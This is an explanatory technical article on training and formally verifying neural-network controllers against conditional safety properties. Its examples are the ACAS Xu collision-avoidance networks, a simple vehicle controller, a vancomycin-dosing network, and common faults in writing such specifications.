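# Training neural networks to satisfy conditional safety properties over input regions

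## Conditional safety properties and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs of f agree with a collection of examples. Engineers who put a network in charge of a vehicle often also need its output to stay within certain limits for every input of a certain kind, including inputs missing from the examples. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never advise an aircraft to hold its course while another flies straight at it from half a kilometre away.

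Requirements of this kind have the form

∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x))

or, in words: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. P is the precondition, a condition on the input that fixes when the requirement applies. Q is the postcondition, which the output must then meet. The whole is a conditional safety property, and the inputs that satisfy P make up its precondition region. Outside that region the property places no limit on the network at all.

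*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around a slightly restricted version of this form. The network may appear in Q but not in P, and P may only combine constant lower and upper bounds on individual inputs. With one lower and one upper bound for each input, the region is a box, or hyper-rectangle. Q is less restricted. Flinkow and colleagues point out that when an intruder is dangerously close, the sensible requirement is "do not advise that the way is clear", which leaves every turn open, rather than "advise a strong left turn". A postcondition usually just excludes some wrong answers, while a labelled training example specifies one right answer.

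Training a network to fit data rarely makes it satisfy such a property. Ordinary training lowers the average error over finitely many examples, and that average can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong at a few inputs. A single violation is enough to break a property that must hold for every input in a region. The average also doesn't weight errors that violate Q more heavily than harmless ones.

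More data narrows the gaps between labelled inputs but does not eliminate them. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) studied a collision-avoidance network for which they had 2,662,704 labelled inputs, a large number for a function of five variables. They grouped the inputs into clusters with a single label each, then searched the 40 densest clusters for points that the network labelled differently. They proved that 18 clusters contain no such points and found some in six others. In four of those six, the points remained errors under a stricter test that the network's developers had proposed. In one error, the network advised a strong left turn when a strong right was correct. Domain experts considered these border cases of little practical interest but agreed that they were real errors.

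### From a lookup table to 45 networks

That network belongs to ACAS Xu, the standard test case in this field. Large commercial aircraft must already carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of systems that derives its alerts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decision-making under uncertainty. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises only on horizontal manoeuvres.

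According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the ACAS Xu developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. They later replaced that network with an array of 45 to make lookups faster. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB. They are early prototypes, so results about them should not be read as results about a certified aircraft system.

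Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers cut down to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Five times nine gives 45. Katz and colleagues write N<sub>2,3</sub> for the network that belongs to the second previous advisory (weak left) and the third time value (5 seconds). The other five quantities are the inputs of every network:

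- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the heading of the own aircraft (the "ownship")
- the intruder's heading, measured the same way
- the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, and the highest score marks the worst option, which is the reverse of how classifiers usually work.

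### The ten properties

Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. That is a lot of coverage for a lookup table with finitely many entries, but a neural network is a continuous function, so infinitely many inputs remain untested. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and set out to prove them. "COC" in the table stands for clear of conflict.

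| Property | Situation | Requirement on the scores | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | COC is at most 1,500 | All 45 | Proved for 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC is not the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory was not COC | Violated by 35, proved for 1 |
| 3 | Intruder close, directly ahead, approaching | COC is not the lowest | 42 | Proved for all |
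| 4 | Intruder close, directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | COC is not the lowest | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is the lowest | N<sub>1,1</sub> | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC is the lowest | N<sub>1,1</sub> | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn is the lowest | N<sub>1,9</sub> | Timeout |
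| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left is the lowest | N<sub>2,9</sub> | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is the lowest | N<sub>3,3</sub> | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | COC is the lowest | N<sub>4,5</sub> | Proved |

The input regions differ greatly in size. Property 5 confines the intruder to a distance of 250 to 400 feet and its heading to a band 0.005 radians wide. Property 7 covers every angle, every distance up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The input bounds do not always express the whole precondition. "Large vertical separation" and "previous advisory weak left" are not among the five inputs, so a property with those conditions expresses them through the choice of network.

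Most later work on training and repair uses Property 2. It states that if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, then the score for clear of conflict must not be the highest of the five. The property does not restrict either angle.

This requirement is weak. The network may still advise a turn away from a slow aircraft 17 kilometres away, but it must not rank "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) below all four turns. The postcondition is a disjunction, since it holds if any one of the turns has a higher, and therefore worse, score than clear of conflict.

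Property 2 also applies to only a small region. If the ranges in property 7 are the limits of the input space, the region covers about one five-thousandth of its volume. If 2.66 million training inputs were spread evenly over that space, roughly 500 would fall in the region. That is a small sample for five dimensions, and the ordinary training loss does not distinguish those inputs from the rest.

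### Which networks violate which property

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, combines the network's equations with the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, because it lies in the precondition region and its output violates the postcondition. If no such input exists, the property holds. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* that a verifier can also end without an answer, because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

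The ReLU units make verification difficult. Each one is either active or inactive, the network is linear once all of them are fixed, and 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Reluplex splits a unit into these two cases only when necessary. Even so, the 41 proofs for property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing in total. By comparison, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the competition allowed verifiers 116 seconds per case.

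Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of network and property in total. They proved the property for 130 pairs, ran out of time on five and found counterexamples for 36. Of these, 35 concern property 2 and one concerns property 8.

Later papers also count 36 failures, but with a different breakdown. Dong and colleagues count 34 networks that fail property 2, one that fails property 7 and one that fails property 8. The failure of property 7 resolves one of the 2017 timeouts. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested on property 2, the 2017 table lists only one that satisfies it, but Dong and colleagues leave two off their list of failures, N<sub>3,3</sub> and N<sub>4,2</sub>. This discrepancy is harder to explain, because a counterexample found by a verifier should be valid.

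The most likely explanation is that Reluplex produced a false counterexample in 2017. Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee correct answers. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that Reluplex gave an incorrect result in the paper's own tests on these networks. Two other papers, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), also give 34 for property 2, and 34 is the figure to use.

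The number of failures is also easy to confuse with the number of unsafe networks. N<sub>2,9</sub> fails both property 2 and property 8, so the 36 failures in Dong and colleagues fall on 35 networks. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), however, gives 36 unsafe networks and nine safe ones. Adding N<sub>1,9</sub>, which fails property 7, to the 2017 count of 35 would give 36. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) work with 34 unsafe networks in *SpecRepair*, but their results list only 33 for property 2. The missing network is N<sub>5,3</sub>, in which Dong and colleagues had the fewest pieces of the region to repair, two compared with as many as 22 in other networks. Repair rates from different papers are therefore not always calculated over the same set of cases.

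Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour that violates property 2 was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network used when the previous advisory was "strong left" may keep preferring a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, showed that the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to imitate. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation and led the developers to plan a retraining.

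The researchers who introduced property 2, the most popular test case for making networks safe, did not consider violations of it unsafe. It is still a valid test of a training method, because whether the method can make a network meet a stated condition throughout a stated region does not depend on whether the condition was well chosen. But repairing property 2 on 34 networks does not necessarily make aircraft safer.

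### Ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training, a method for training against worst cases, existed before anyone applied it to properties like these. It came from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can change a network's output. The method trains the network on the worst small change that a search can find.

Take a data point x with correct label y. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it:

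B(x; ε) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε }

Researchers commonly measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate (the maximum norm), and the ball is then a small cube with x at its centre. Writing L for the prediction loss and θ for the weights, adversarial training solves

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>x′ ∈ B(x; ε)</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation looks for the point in the ball at which the network does worst. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point. The two alternate throughout training, because every change in the weights can move the worst point somewhere else.

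Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so Madry and colleagues proposed projected gradient descent (PGD) as an approximation. The search starts at x or at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇<sub>x′</sub> L) )

The gradient ∇<sub>x′</sub> L gives the direction in which each input coordinate raises the loss, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. If the ball is a cube, Π resets any coordinate that has passed its limit to that limit. The method is called "descent" even though its steps increase the loss. The search stops after a fixed number of steps and uses the last point in place of the true maximum.

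PGD may not find the true maximum, because it follows the local slope and can settle on a point that is bad but not the worst. A search that finds no error therefore does not prove that there is none.

This procedure is based on local robustness, which means that every input in the ball around x gets the same label as x. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues show that local robustness is a special case of the general form, with the cube as the precondition region and "the correct class has the highest score" as the postcondition. Katz and colleagues also tested it on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. The network was robust at all five radii for three of the points. At another point, the verifier found an error at radius 0.05 but proved there was none at 0.025.

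Results like these concern the neighbourhoods of five points, so they do not apply to property 2, whose region is not centred on any data point and whose postcondition does not name a correct label. Training for property 2 by the same scheme requires replacing the ball with the precondition region, and the prediction loss with a measure of how far the output is from satisfying Q, as Flinkow and colleagues do.

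### Three measures of success

Test accuracy does not measure whether a trained network satisfies a safety property, so researchers need separate metrics. Constraint accuracy (CAcc) is the share of inputs sampled randomly from the region for which the postcondition holds. Constraint security (CSec) is the share of test cases in which a gradient search such as PGD finds no violation. Verified satisfaction (CSat) is the share of test cases for which a verifier proves that no violation exists.

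Only the last of these matches the words "for every input", and its result can differ greatly from that of the first. For network N<sub>2,7</sub> and property 2, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives a provable lower bound of 2.35% on the share of the region that violates the property. Random sampling could therefore give a constraint accuracy as high as 97.65%, even though the network does not satisfy the property.

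On the same test cases, CSat cannot exceed CSec if the verifier is sound, since a gradient search cannot find a violation where none exists. A gap between the two could mean that the search missed real violations or that the verifier ran out of time on safe cases.

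## Writing the property from a safety requirement

The ACAS Xu properties restrict a network's scores directly, but most safety requirements concern a physical system. For example, a vehicle must stay behind a line, or the concentration of a drug must stay below a toxic level. To train or verify a network for such a requirement, engineers first have to derive a precondition and a postcondition stated in terms of only the network's inputs and outputs. This requires a model of how the physical system responds to the network's outputs.

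### A controller that must stop at a limit

One example is a vehicle at position x on a straight line. In each time step, a network f takes x as input and outputs a control action u between -1 and 1, and the vehicle moves to x + 0.1u. The safety requirement is that x never exceeds 1.

The requirement does not mention u, but the model of the motion supplies the link. The next position must be at most 1, so x + 0.1u ≤ 1, which rearranges to

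u ≤ 10(1 - x)

This inequality and the condition x ≤ 1 define the exact safety envelope, which is the set of states, and the actions allowed in each, that keep the system safe. At x = 0.95 the vehicle may use any action up to 0.5, and at x = 1 it may not move forward. At x = 0.9 the bound equals 1, the largest available action, so the envelope restricts the network only for x above 0.9. The precondition region can therefore be the interval [0.9, 1].

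But the bound changes with x, while a postcondition Q(f(x)) concerns only the output. One way around this is to copy the input into the output. The extended network g(x) = f(x) + 10x then has to satisfy the fixed bound g(x) ≤ 10. One of the benchmarks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, does this. Its proposers added a connection from input to output in an aircraft-taxiing network because the competition's file format could not express a postcondition that depends on the input.

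It is simpler to replace the moving bound with a constant one:

if x is in [0.9, 1], then u ≤ 0

This rule is sufficient because the vehicle never moves forward inside the interval, and from below 0.9 it can advance by at most 0.1, so it cannot pass 1 in either case. The rule is also stricter than necessary. Over the interval, it excludes one third of the actions that the exact envelope allows. Using two boxes, with u ≤ 0.5 on [0.9, 0.95] and u ≤ 0 on [0.95, 1], reduces the excluded share to one sixth. More boxes reduce it further, but each adds a property to train and verify.

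A less obvious drawback is that the network must begin to slow down before the rule applies. Neural networks are continuous, so the output cannot jump from 1 just below x = 0.9 to 0 at x = 0.9.

### Forward invariance

The rule covers a single time step, but it keeps the vehicle safe forever. If the vehicle starts at or below 1, its next position is also at or below 1, so the rule applies again at the following step, and so on. The set of positions x ≤ 1 is therefore forward invariant under this controller, meaning that from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

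In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) state the general result that a set of states is safe for all time if every state in it satisfies the safety constraint (constraint satisfaction) and the set is forward invariant. These conditions are sufficient, which is all a proof of safety needs. The paper also calls them necessary, which is slightly too strong. If the system leaves a safe state and afterwards visits only other safe states, the set containing just that first state is safe for all time but not forward invariant.

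In the vehicle example, the invariant set is the same as the set of permitted positions because the vehicle can stop at once. The two sets differ when the vehicle has momentum. Suppose that u changes the speed v instead, and the position changes by 0.1v per step. A vehicle at position 0.99 with speed 1 is still within the limit, but its next position is 1.09 whatever the network outputs. So no controller can make the set of states with x at most 1 forward invariant. The engineer has to find a smaller set that excludes the states where it is already too late to brake, and write the network property for that set.

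### Vancomycin dosing

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little fails to treat the infection. The network reads the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose every 12 hours.

Their theorem is about the patient, not the network. If the starting concentration is at most a limit C<sub>safe</sub> and the dosing interval is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, the total concentration never exceeds C<sub>safe</sub>, regardless of the number of doses.

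The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V and assumes that the body clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D · k<sub>a</sub> / (V(k<sub>a</sub> - k<sub>e</sub>)) · (e<sup>-k<sub>e</sub>t</sup> - e<sup>-k<sub>a</sub>t</sup>)

where k<sub>a</sub> is the rate of absorption and k<sub>e</sub> the rate of elimination. The curve rises to a peak at t = ln(k<sub>a</sub>/k<sub>e</sub>) / (k<sub>a</sub> - k<sub>e</sub>) and then falls. Write K for the peak that one unit of drug causes. The property that the network needs is

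for every concentration c from 0 to C<sub>safe</sub>: c + K · f(c) ≤ C<sub>safe</sub>

This condition can be rearranged to f(c) ≤ (C<sub>safe</sub> - c)/K, which has the same form as the vehicle's envelope. It limits the peak concentration, which occurs between doses, because a limit on the concentration at the next dosing time would miss the peak.

The theorem follows from this property by induction over the doses. When the network chooses a new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution c can only fall. The new dose adds at most K · f(c). The total therefore stays at or below C<sub>safe</sub>, and the same argument applies to the next dose. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine. The Rocq proof covers all the exponentials and the unlimited time span. The condition left for the network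 is linear, since K is a constant once the patient's parameters are fixed, and neural network verifiers can handle linear conditions.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network by supervised learning. They simulated 50 patients over 24 days with a hand-written dosing rule, which produced pairs of patient state and dose, about 2,400 if every 12-hour step yields one. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units learned to reproduce those doses by minimising the mean squared error for 50 epochs. The loss did not include the safety property. They mention property-driven training as an option but did not use it, so their result is evidence about writing and verifying a property, not about training for one.

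For the verification, they wrote the property in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks. Vehicle translated it into queries for the verifier Marabou and into a statement that Rocq can use. The precondition region is a box: concentration from 0 to C<sub>safe</sub>, temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell count from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, age from 18 to 89 and weight from 50 to 100 kg. The theorem depends only on the concentration, but the network's output depends on all five inputs, so the cap has to hold for every combination of inputs in the box. Marabou also had to prove that the dose is never negative, because the induction assumes this.

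The guarantee is narrower than "this controller never overdoses a patient". As printed, the definition of total concentration includes only the doses that the controller gives. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is missing from the total. The same induction would probably cover that drug if the body has finished absorbing it, but the printed theorem does not. Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate to check, so a bug in Marabou or the translation would undermine the proof. A network that never gives any drug satisfies both the cap and the non-negativity condition, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

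### Envelopes that a network has to learn

Nobody can easily write down the envelope for a robot arm or a walking robot by hand. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network, V, to represent it. They start from a given controller and a constraint function h, where h(s) ≤ 0 means that state s is currently safe. V(s) should approximate the highest value that h will ever reach if the system starts in s, so the states with V(s) ≤ 0 make up the envelope. Writing s′ for the state that follows s under the controller, the conditions for safety are

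- V(s) ≤ 0 → h(s) ≤ 0 (constraint satisfaction)
- V(s) ≤ 0 → V(s′) ≤ 0 (forward invariance)

These look like conditional safety properties, but their precondition contains a network, whereas verifiers normally take bounds on the inputs. Yang and colleagues solve this by joining V, the controller and the model of the dynamics into one network that takes s and outputs the pair (V(s), V(s′)). The precondition region becomes the box of all possible states, and the postcondition requires either a positive first output or a second output of at most zero. The conversion works for their verification method if the state space is a box and all three functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.

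The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 uses this construction. It covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and provides two versions of the certificate V for each task, one from initial training and one fine-tuned against counterexamples. In the 12 cases that Kaulen and colleagues report, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in six and found counterexamples in the other six. NeuralSAT also found counterexamples in six but proved the property in four, and PyRAT proved it in two.

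In the same competition, PyRAT decided 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu cases, on networks with about 13,000 parameters. The cersyve networks are smaller, with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. A likely reason for the difference in results is that the cersyve properties cover the entire state space and contain the controller and the dynamics as well as V, though the time limits may also have differed.

A verified envelope can also be used to filter the actions of other controllers. Yang and colleagues describe a safety filter that predicts the next state under any untrusted controller's action. If V is at most zero at that state, the filter passes the action on. Otherwise it substitutes the action of the controller for which V was verified. The untrusted controller then doesn't have to be trained for safety, but the filter needs a reliable prediction of the next state at every step.

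### Faults in the specification

A verifier checks the network against the property as written, so a fault in the property can go undetected through both training and a successful proof. Engineers can find the common faults with tests that need few resources compared with training.

It is easy to write a property's bounds in the wrong units. Most networks receive normalised inputs, with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation, while requirements use metres or degrees. For example, if the vehicle's positions have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, the region [0.9, 1] corresponds to normalised inputs from 1.6 to 2.0. If someone applies the bounds 0.9 and 1 to the normalised input by mistake, the property covers positions from 0.725 to 0.75, where the vehicle needs no restriction. The proof may then succeed without showing that the network meets the requirement.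 A simple test is to pass a few physical states whose status is known through the deployed system's normalisation code and check that they fall inside or outside the region as they should. Outputs need the same check. Sirman and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the normalisation into the specification, so that the bounds stay in clinical units.

Another common mistake is to write the same property twice, once for the verifier and once as a training loss. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, warn that translating a logical property into a training objective by hand leads to major discrepancies. They favour compiling both versions from a single text, as Vehicle does. Where that is not possible, it helps to compare the two versions at randomly drawn inputs. The loss should be zero exactly where the verifier's version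 of the property holds or, if the loss uses another threshold, on the correct side of that threshold.

If the vancomycin specification left out the temperature limits, the property would have to hold for a patient at 400 °C, and the verifier could return counterexamples that match no real patient. A script can check that every input has finite lower and upper bounds. A bound that the derivation assumes but nothing enforces is more dangerous. The vehicle's rule omits positions below 0.9 because its derivation assumes u never exceeds 1. If the network's output is not clipped, it may return u = 2 at x = 0.85, which moves the vehicle to 1.05 without violating the written property. Such gaps can be found by listing every assumption in the derivation with the line of code or additional property that guarantees it.

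A property with an empty precondition region is true of every network. The region can be empty because two bounds are swapped or because its conditions exclude each other. The quickest test is to replace the postcondition with one that is always false and run the verifier. It should return a counterexample at once. If it reports a proof instead, the region is empty.

The danger is greater when the precondition is learned. Yang and colleagues found that training V on counterexamples can shrink the envelope until it is empty, and both safety conditions then hold trivially. To counter this, they look for states just outside the envelope that satisfy the constraint and enter the envelope in one step. Adding such a state to a valid envelope keeps it valid, so they train V to include these states. A suitable test is to sample the state space and report the fraction the envelope covers alongside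 the verification result.

A region can also contain points that the running system never reaches. If it never reaches any of them, the property adds no safety, and training may sacrifice accuracy elsewhere to satisfy it. Developers can check for this by logging the states that a simulation visits and counting those in the region, although a count of zero does not prove that the region is unreachable. The same log can also reveal dangerous states that no precondition covers. Some boxes include combinations of values that are possible individually but not together, and excluding them requires preconditions that relate several inputs.

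Two properties can each be sensible but impossible to satisfy together. For example, a second rule might keep the vehicle moving by requiring u ≥ 0.5 whenever x is in [0, 0.9]. At x = 0.9 both rules apply, and no action is both at least 0.5 and at most 0. The two regions need a gap between them. Excluding only x = 0.9 from the new rule is not enough, because a continuous network's output cannot jump from 0.5 to 0. One can test a set of properties by intersecting their boxes and searching each non-empty intersection for an output that meets all the postconditions.

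Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. For example, three rules for a collision-avoidance network might require its advisory to be "left or right", "right or straight" and "left or straight". Any two of these rules have one advisory in common, but no advisory satisfies all three.

*Vancomycert* contains such a conflict. Marabou cannot handle the strict inequalities that arise when it searches for violations of a "≤" condition, so Sirman and colleagues changed the conditions to "<". At c = C<sub>safe</sub>, the strict cap then requires a negative dose, while the changed non-negativity condition requires a positive one. They resolved this by applying the cap only up to 99% of C<sub>safe</sub>. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε, which they count as zero. This solution is sound only if the equipment gives no drug when the network outputs less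 than ε.

Small changes at a boundary can also change what a verifier must prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Under that rule, one verifier could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In the vehicle example, a network that outputs u = 0 at x = 1 and beyond meets the exact envelope at the limit. But an input tolerance of 0.0001 also admits x = 1.0001, where the envelope requires u ≤ -0.001, so the network fails. The 2026 competition therefore checks inputs against the exact bounds and allows a tolerance only on the outputs. Adding a margin to the property, such as u ≤ -0.01 in place of u ≤ 0, can reduce the problem.

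Rounded constants need a similar check. The value K in the vancomycin property contains irrational numbers, which Vehicle cannot express, so Sirman and colleagues replace each exponential with a slightly larger or smaller number. The rounded K must be larger than the exact K, and which way to round each exponential depends on which of k<sub>a</sub> and k<sub>e</sub> is greater. The explanation in the text of their paper reverses the two cases, but the specification in the appendix has them right. Computing the exact and rounded K for a few sets of parameters would expose such a mistake.

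Finally, the training data may contradict the postcondition. For example, a human driver in the data may advance with u = 0.4 at x = 0.92. The exact envelope permits up to 0.8 there, but the simpler rule permits nothing above 0. The data loss then pulls the network towards 0.4 while the property loss pulls it towards 0, and more training does not remove the conflict. You can find such conflicts by evaluating the postcondition on the labels of all training examples in the region and looking at each violation. Some labels will be wrong, and those data should change. In this example the rule is too strict, and the version with two boxes would permit the driver's action.

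### From the network to the closed loop

A system can be unsafe even if its network satisfies a correctly derived property, because the property follows from the safety requirement only under the model used in the derivation. Three assumptions in the vehicle example illustrate this dependence on the model.

The dynamics may differ from the model. At x = 0.95, the action u = 0.5 satisfies the exact envelope, but if the vehicle actually moves by 0.12u per step, this action takes it to 1.01. An engineer who knows that the factor lies between 0.1 and 0.12 can derive the envelope from the larger value, which gives u ≤ (1 - x)/0.12 and restricts the network from x = 0.88 onwards. In the vancomycin case, a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly than assumed reaches a higher peak than K predicts. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models with several compartments exist,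 but chose the simple one to keep the proof manageable. The Rocq proof covers any suitable parameters, but the verifier checks the network for one set of values at a time, and someone has to supply the right values for each patient.

Because of sensor error, the network's input can differ from the true state. If the vehicle is at 0.91 and the sensor reads 0.89, the simpler rule does not apply, the network may output 1, and the vehicle ends at 1.01. For a sensor error of at most 0.02, the precondition region has to grow from [0.9, 1] to [0.88, 1.02]. The upper end grows too because a vehicle at the limit may appear to be beyond it.

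The property must also account for timing. If each action takes effect one step late, the network's response to position 0.89 arrives when the vehicle is already at 0.99, and an action of 1 then takes it to 1.09. With this delay, the rule has to start at 0.8. The vancomycin theorem also depends on timing, because it assumes that each dose has passed its peak before the next one. A nurse who gives a dose too early breaks that assumption, even if the network's output is correct.

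These corrections widen the region or tighten the bound without changing the form of the property, but each needs a trustworthy limit on the error, which is hard to obtain in practice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes an underwater inspection vehicle with partly unknown dynamics, disturbances from ocean currents, sonar-based perception and limited update rates. It also describes a robotic arm for removing space debris, for which engineers had formalised 20 requirements. The requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed limitations that simulation had not. Runtime monitors did detect faults that the engineers had injected.

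The vehicle's property also gives no protection once an assumption has failed. If a gust pushes the vehicle to 1.01, it is outside the precondition region, and the network may drive it further forward without violating the property. An additional property can cover this case, such as "if x is in [1, 1.1], then u ≤ -0.5". This leaves a short stretch just below 1 in which a continuous network's output can fall from 0 to -0.5. It also brings the vehicle back within the limit in at most two steps, as long as the motion model still holds.

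## What an input region adds to training in small balls around data points

Ordinary adversarial training in ε-balls tends to make a network smoother, and a smoother network may satisfy a safety property without being trained for it directly. Training on the property's precondition region takes extra work, so it is only worthwhile if it achieves something that training in ε-balls does not.

### The two objectives

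Ordinary adversarial training, as described earlier, minimises

E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>x′ ∈ B(x; ε)</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ]

Flinkow and colleagues instead minimise

E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ λ L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) + (1 − λ) max<sub>x′ ∈ R</sub> L<sub>Q</sub>(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′)) ]

Here R is the precondition region, L<sub>Q</sub> is the property loss, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the data relative to the property.

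The ball moves with the data point, while a region such as that of ACAS Xu property 2 is fixed. An exact search of a fixed region would return the same maximum for every data point, so averaging over the data would not change the second term. But PGD searches from different starting points end at different inputs, so averaging spreads the correction over several inputs.

The property objective also needs a separate data term, because Q alone constrains the network very little. For example, a network that always outputs 0 for "clear of conflict" and 1 for every turn satisfies property 2, but it advises "clear of conflict" even on a collision course.

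Setting λ = 0, R = B(x; ε) and L<sub>Q</sub> = L(·, y) turns the second objective into the first. So ε-ball training is the special case in which P means "within ε of the data point x" and Q means "keep the label y". In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) write such a condition as the implication that if ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε, then the network's score for the correct class at z exceeds a threshold. Q can instead require the output to stay close to the output at the data point, with ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. The property loss can then be max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ).

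Both versions create a separate property for each data point. On the ACAS Xu data in *DeepSafe*, ε-ball training would use about 2.66 million properties, each covering a small ball, whereas property 2 is a single property covering a large region.

The general objective therefore changes both the search region and the loss. Researchers have also tried each change separately. *DL2* turned logical constraints into losses, but Flinkow and colleagues point out that its experiments used only ε-balls, although the paper mentions boxes. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) replaced the balls with boxes and kept the ordinary label loss.

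### How much of the region the balls reach

For property 2, the difference in where the search looks can be calculated. Suppose, as before, that the ranges in property 7 are the limits of the input space, and rescale each input to run from 0 to 1. The region of property 2 then has these sides:

| Input | Range in property 2 | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet | 0.079 |
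| Angle to the intruder | unrestricted | 1 |
| Intruder's heading | unrestricted | 1 |
| Ownship's speed | 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.05 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 feet per second | 0.05 |

The product is 0.0198%, the one five-thousandth mentioned earlier.

Cubes of radius 0.025 have sides of 0.05. Covering property 2's region takes 2 × 20 × 20 × 1 × 1 = 800 well-placed cubes, and covering the whole input space takes 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million. The training set is nearly that large, with 2.66 million points, but if they are scattered at random, a point in the input space lies in 0.83 cubes on average, and a share of e<sup>−0.83</sup>, or 44%, of the space lies in none. The uncovered share of property 2's region is a little over half, because the region lies at the edge of the input space in three of the five inputs and no cubes reach it from beyond the edge.

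Smaller balls cover far less of the input space, because the volume of a cube is proportional to the fifth power of its radius. At a radius of 0.01, the cubes cover less than 1% of the space. Data on a regular grid would leave fewer gaps than random data, but even perfectly spaced cubes of this size would cover less than 1%.

Text classifiers face the same problem in more dimensions. They receive each sentence as a vector called an embedding. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) reports that the closest sentences in its data were about 0.05 apart, while the largest radius at which the verifier succeeded was 0.001. A ball that small is unlikely to contain any other sentence.

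Larger balls, with a radius of 0.05, around randomly scattered data points would cover almost all of the ACAS Xu input space. But each ball would extend 3,038 feet in distance and 18 degrees in each angle on either side of its data point, and the network would have to give the same advisory throughout the ball.

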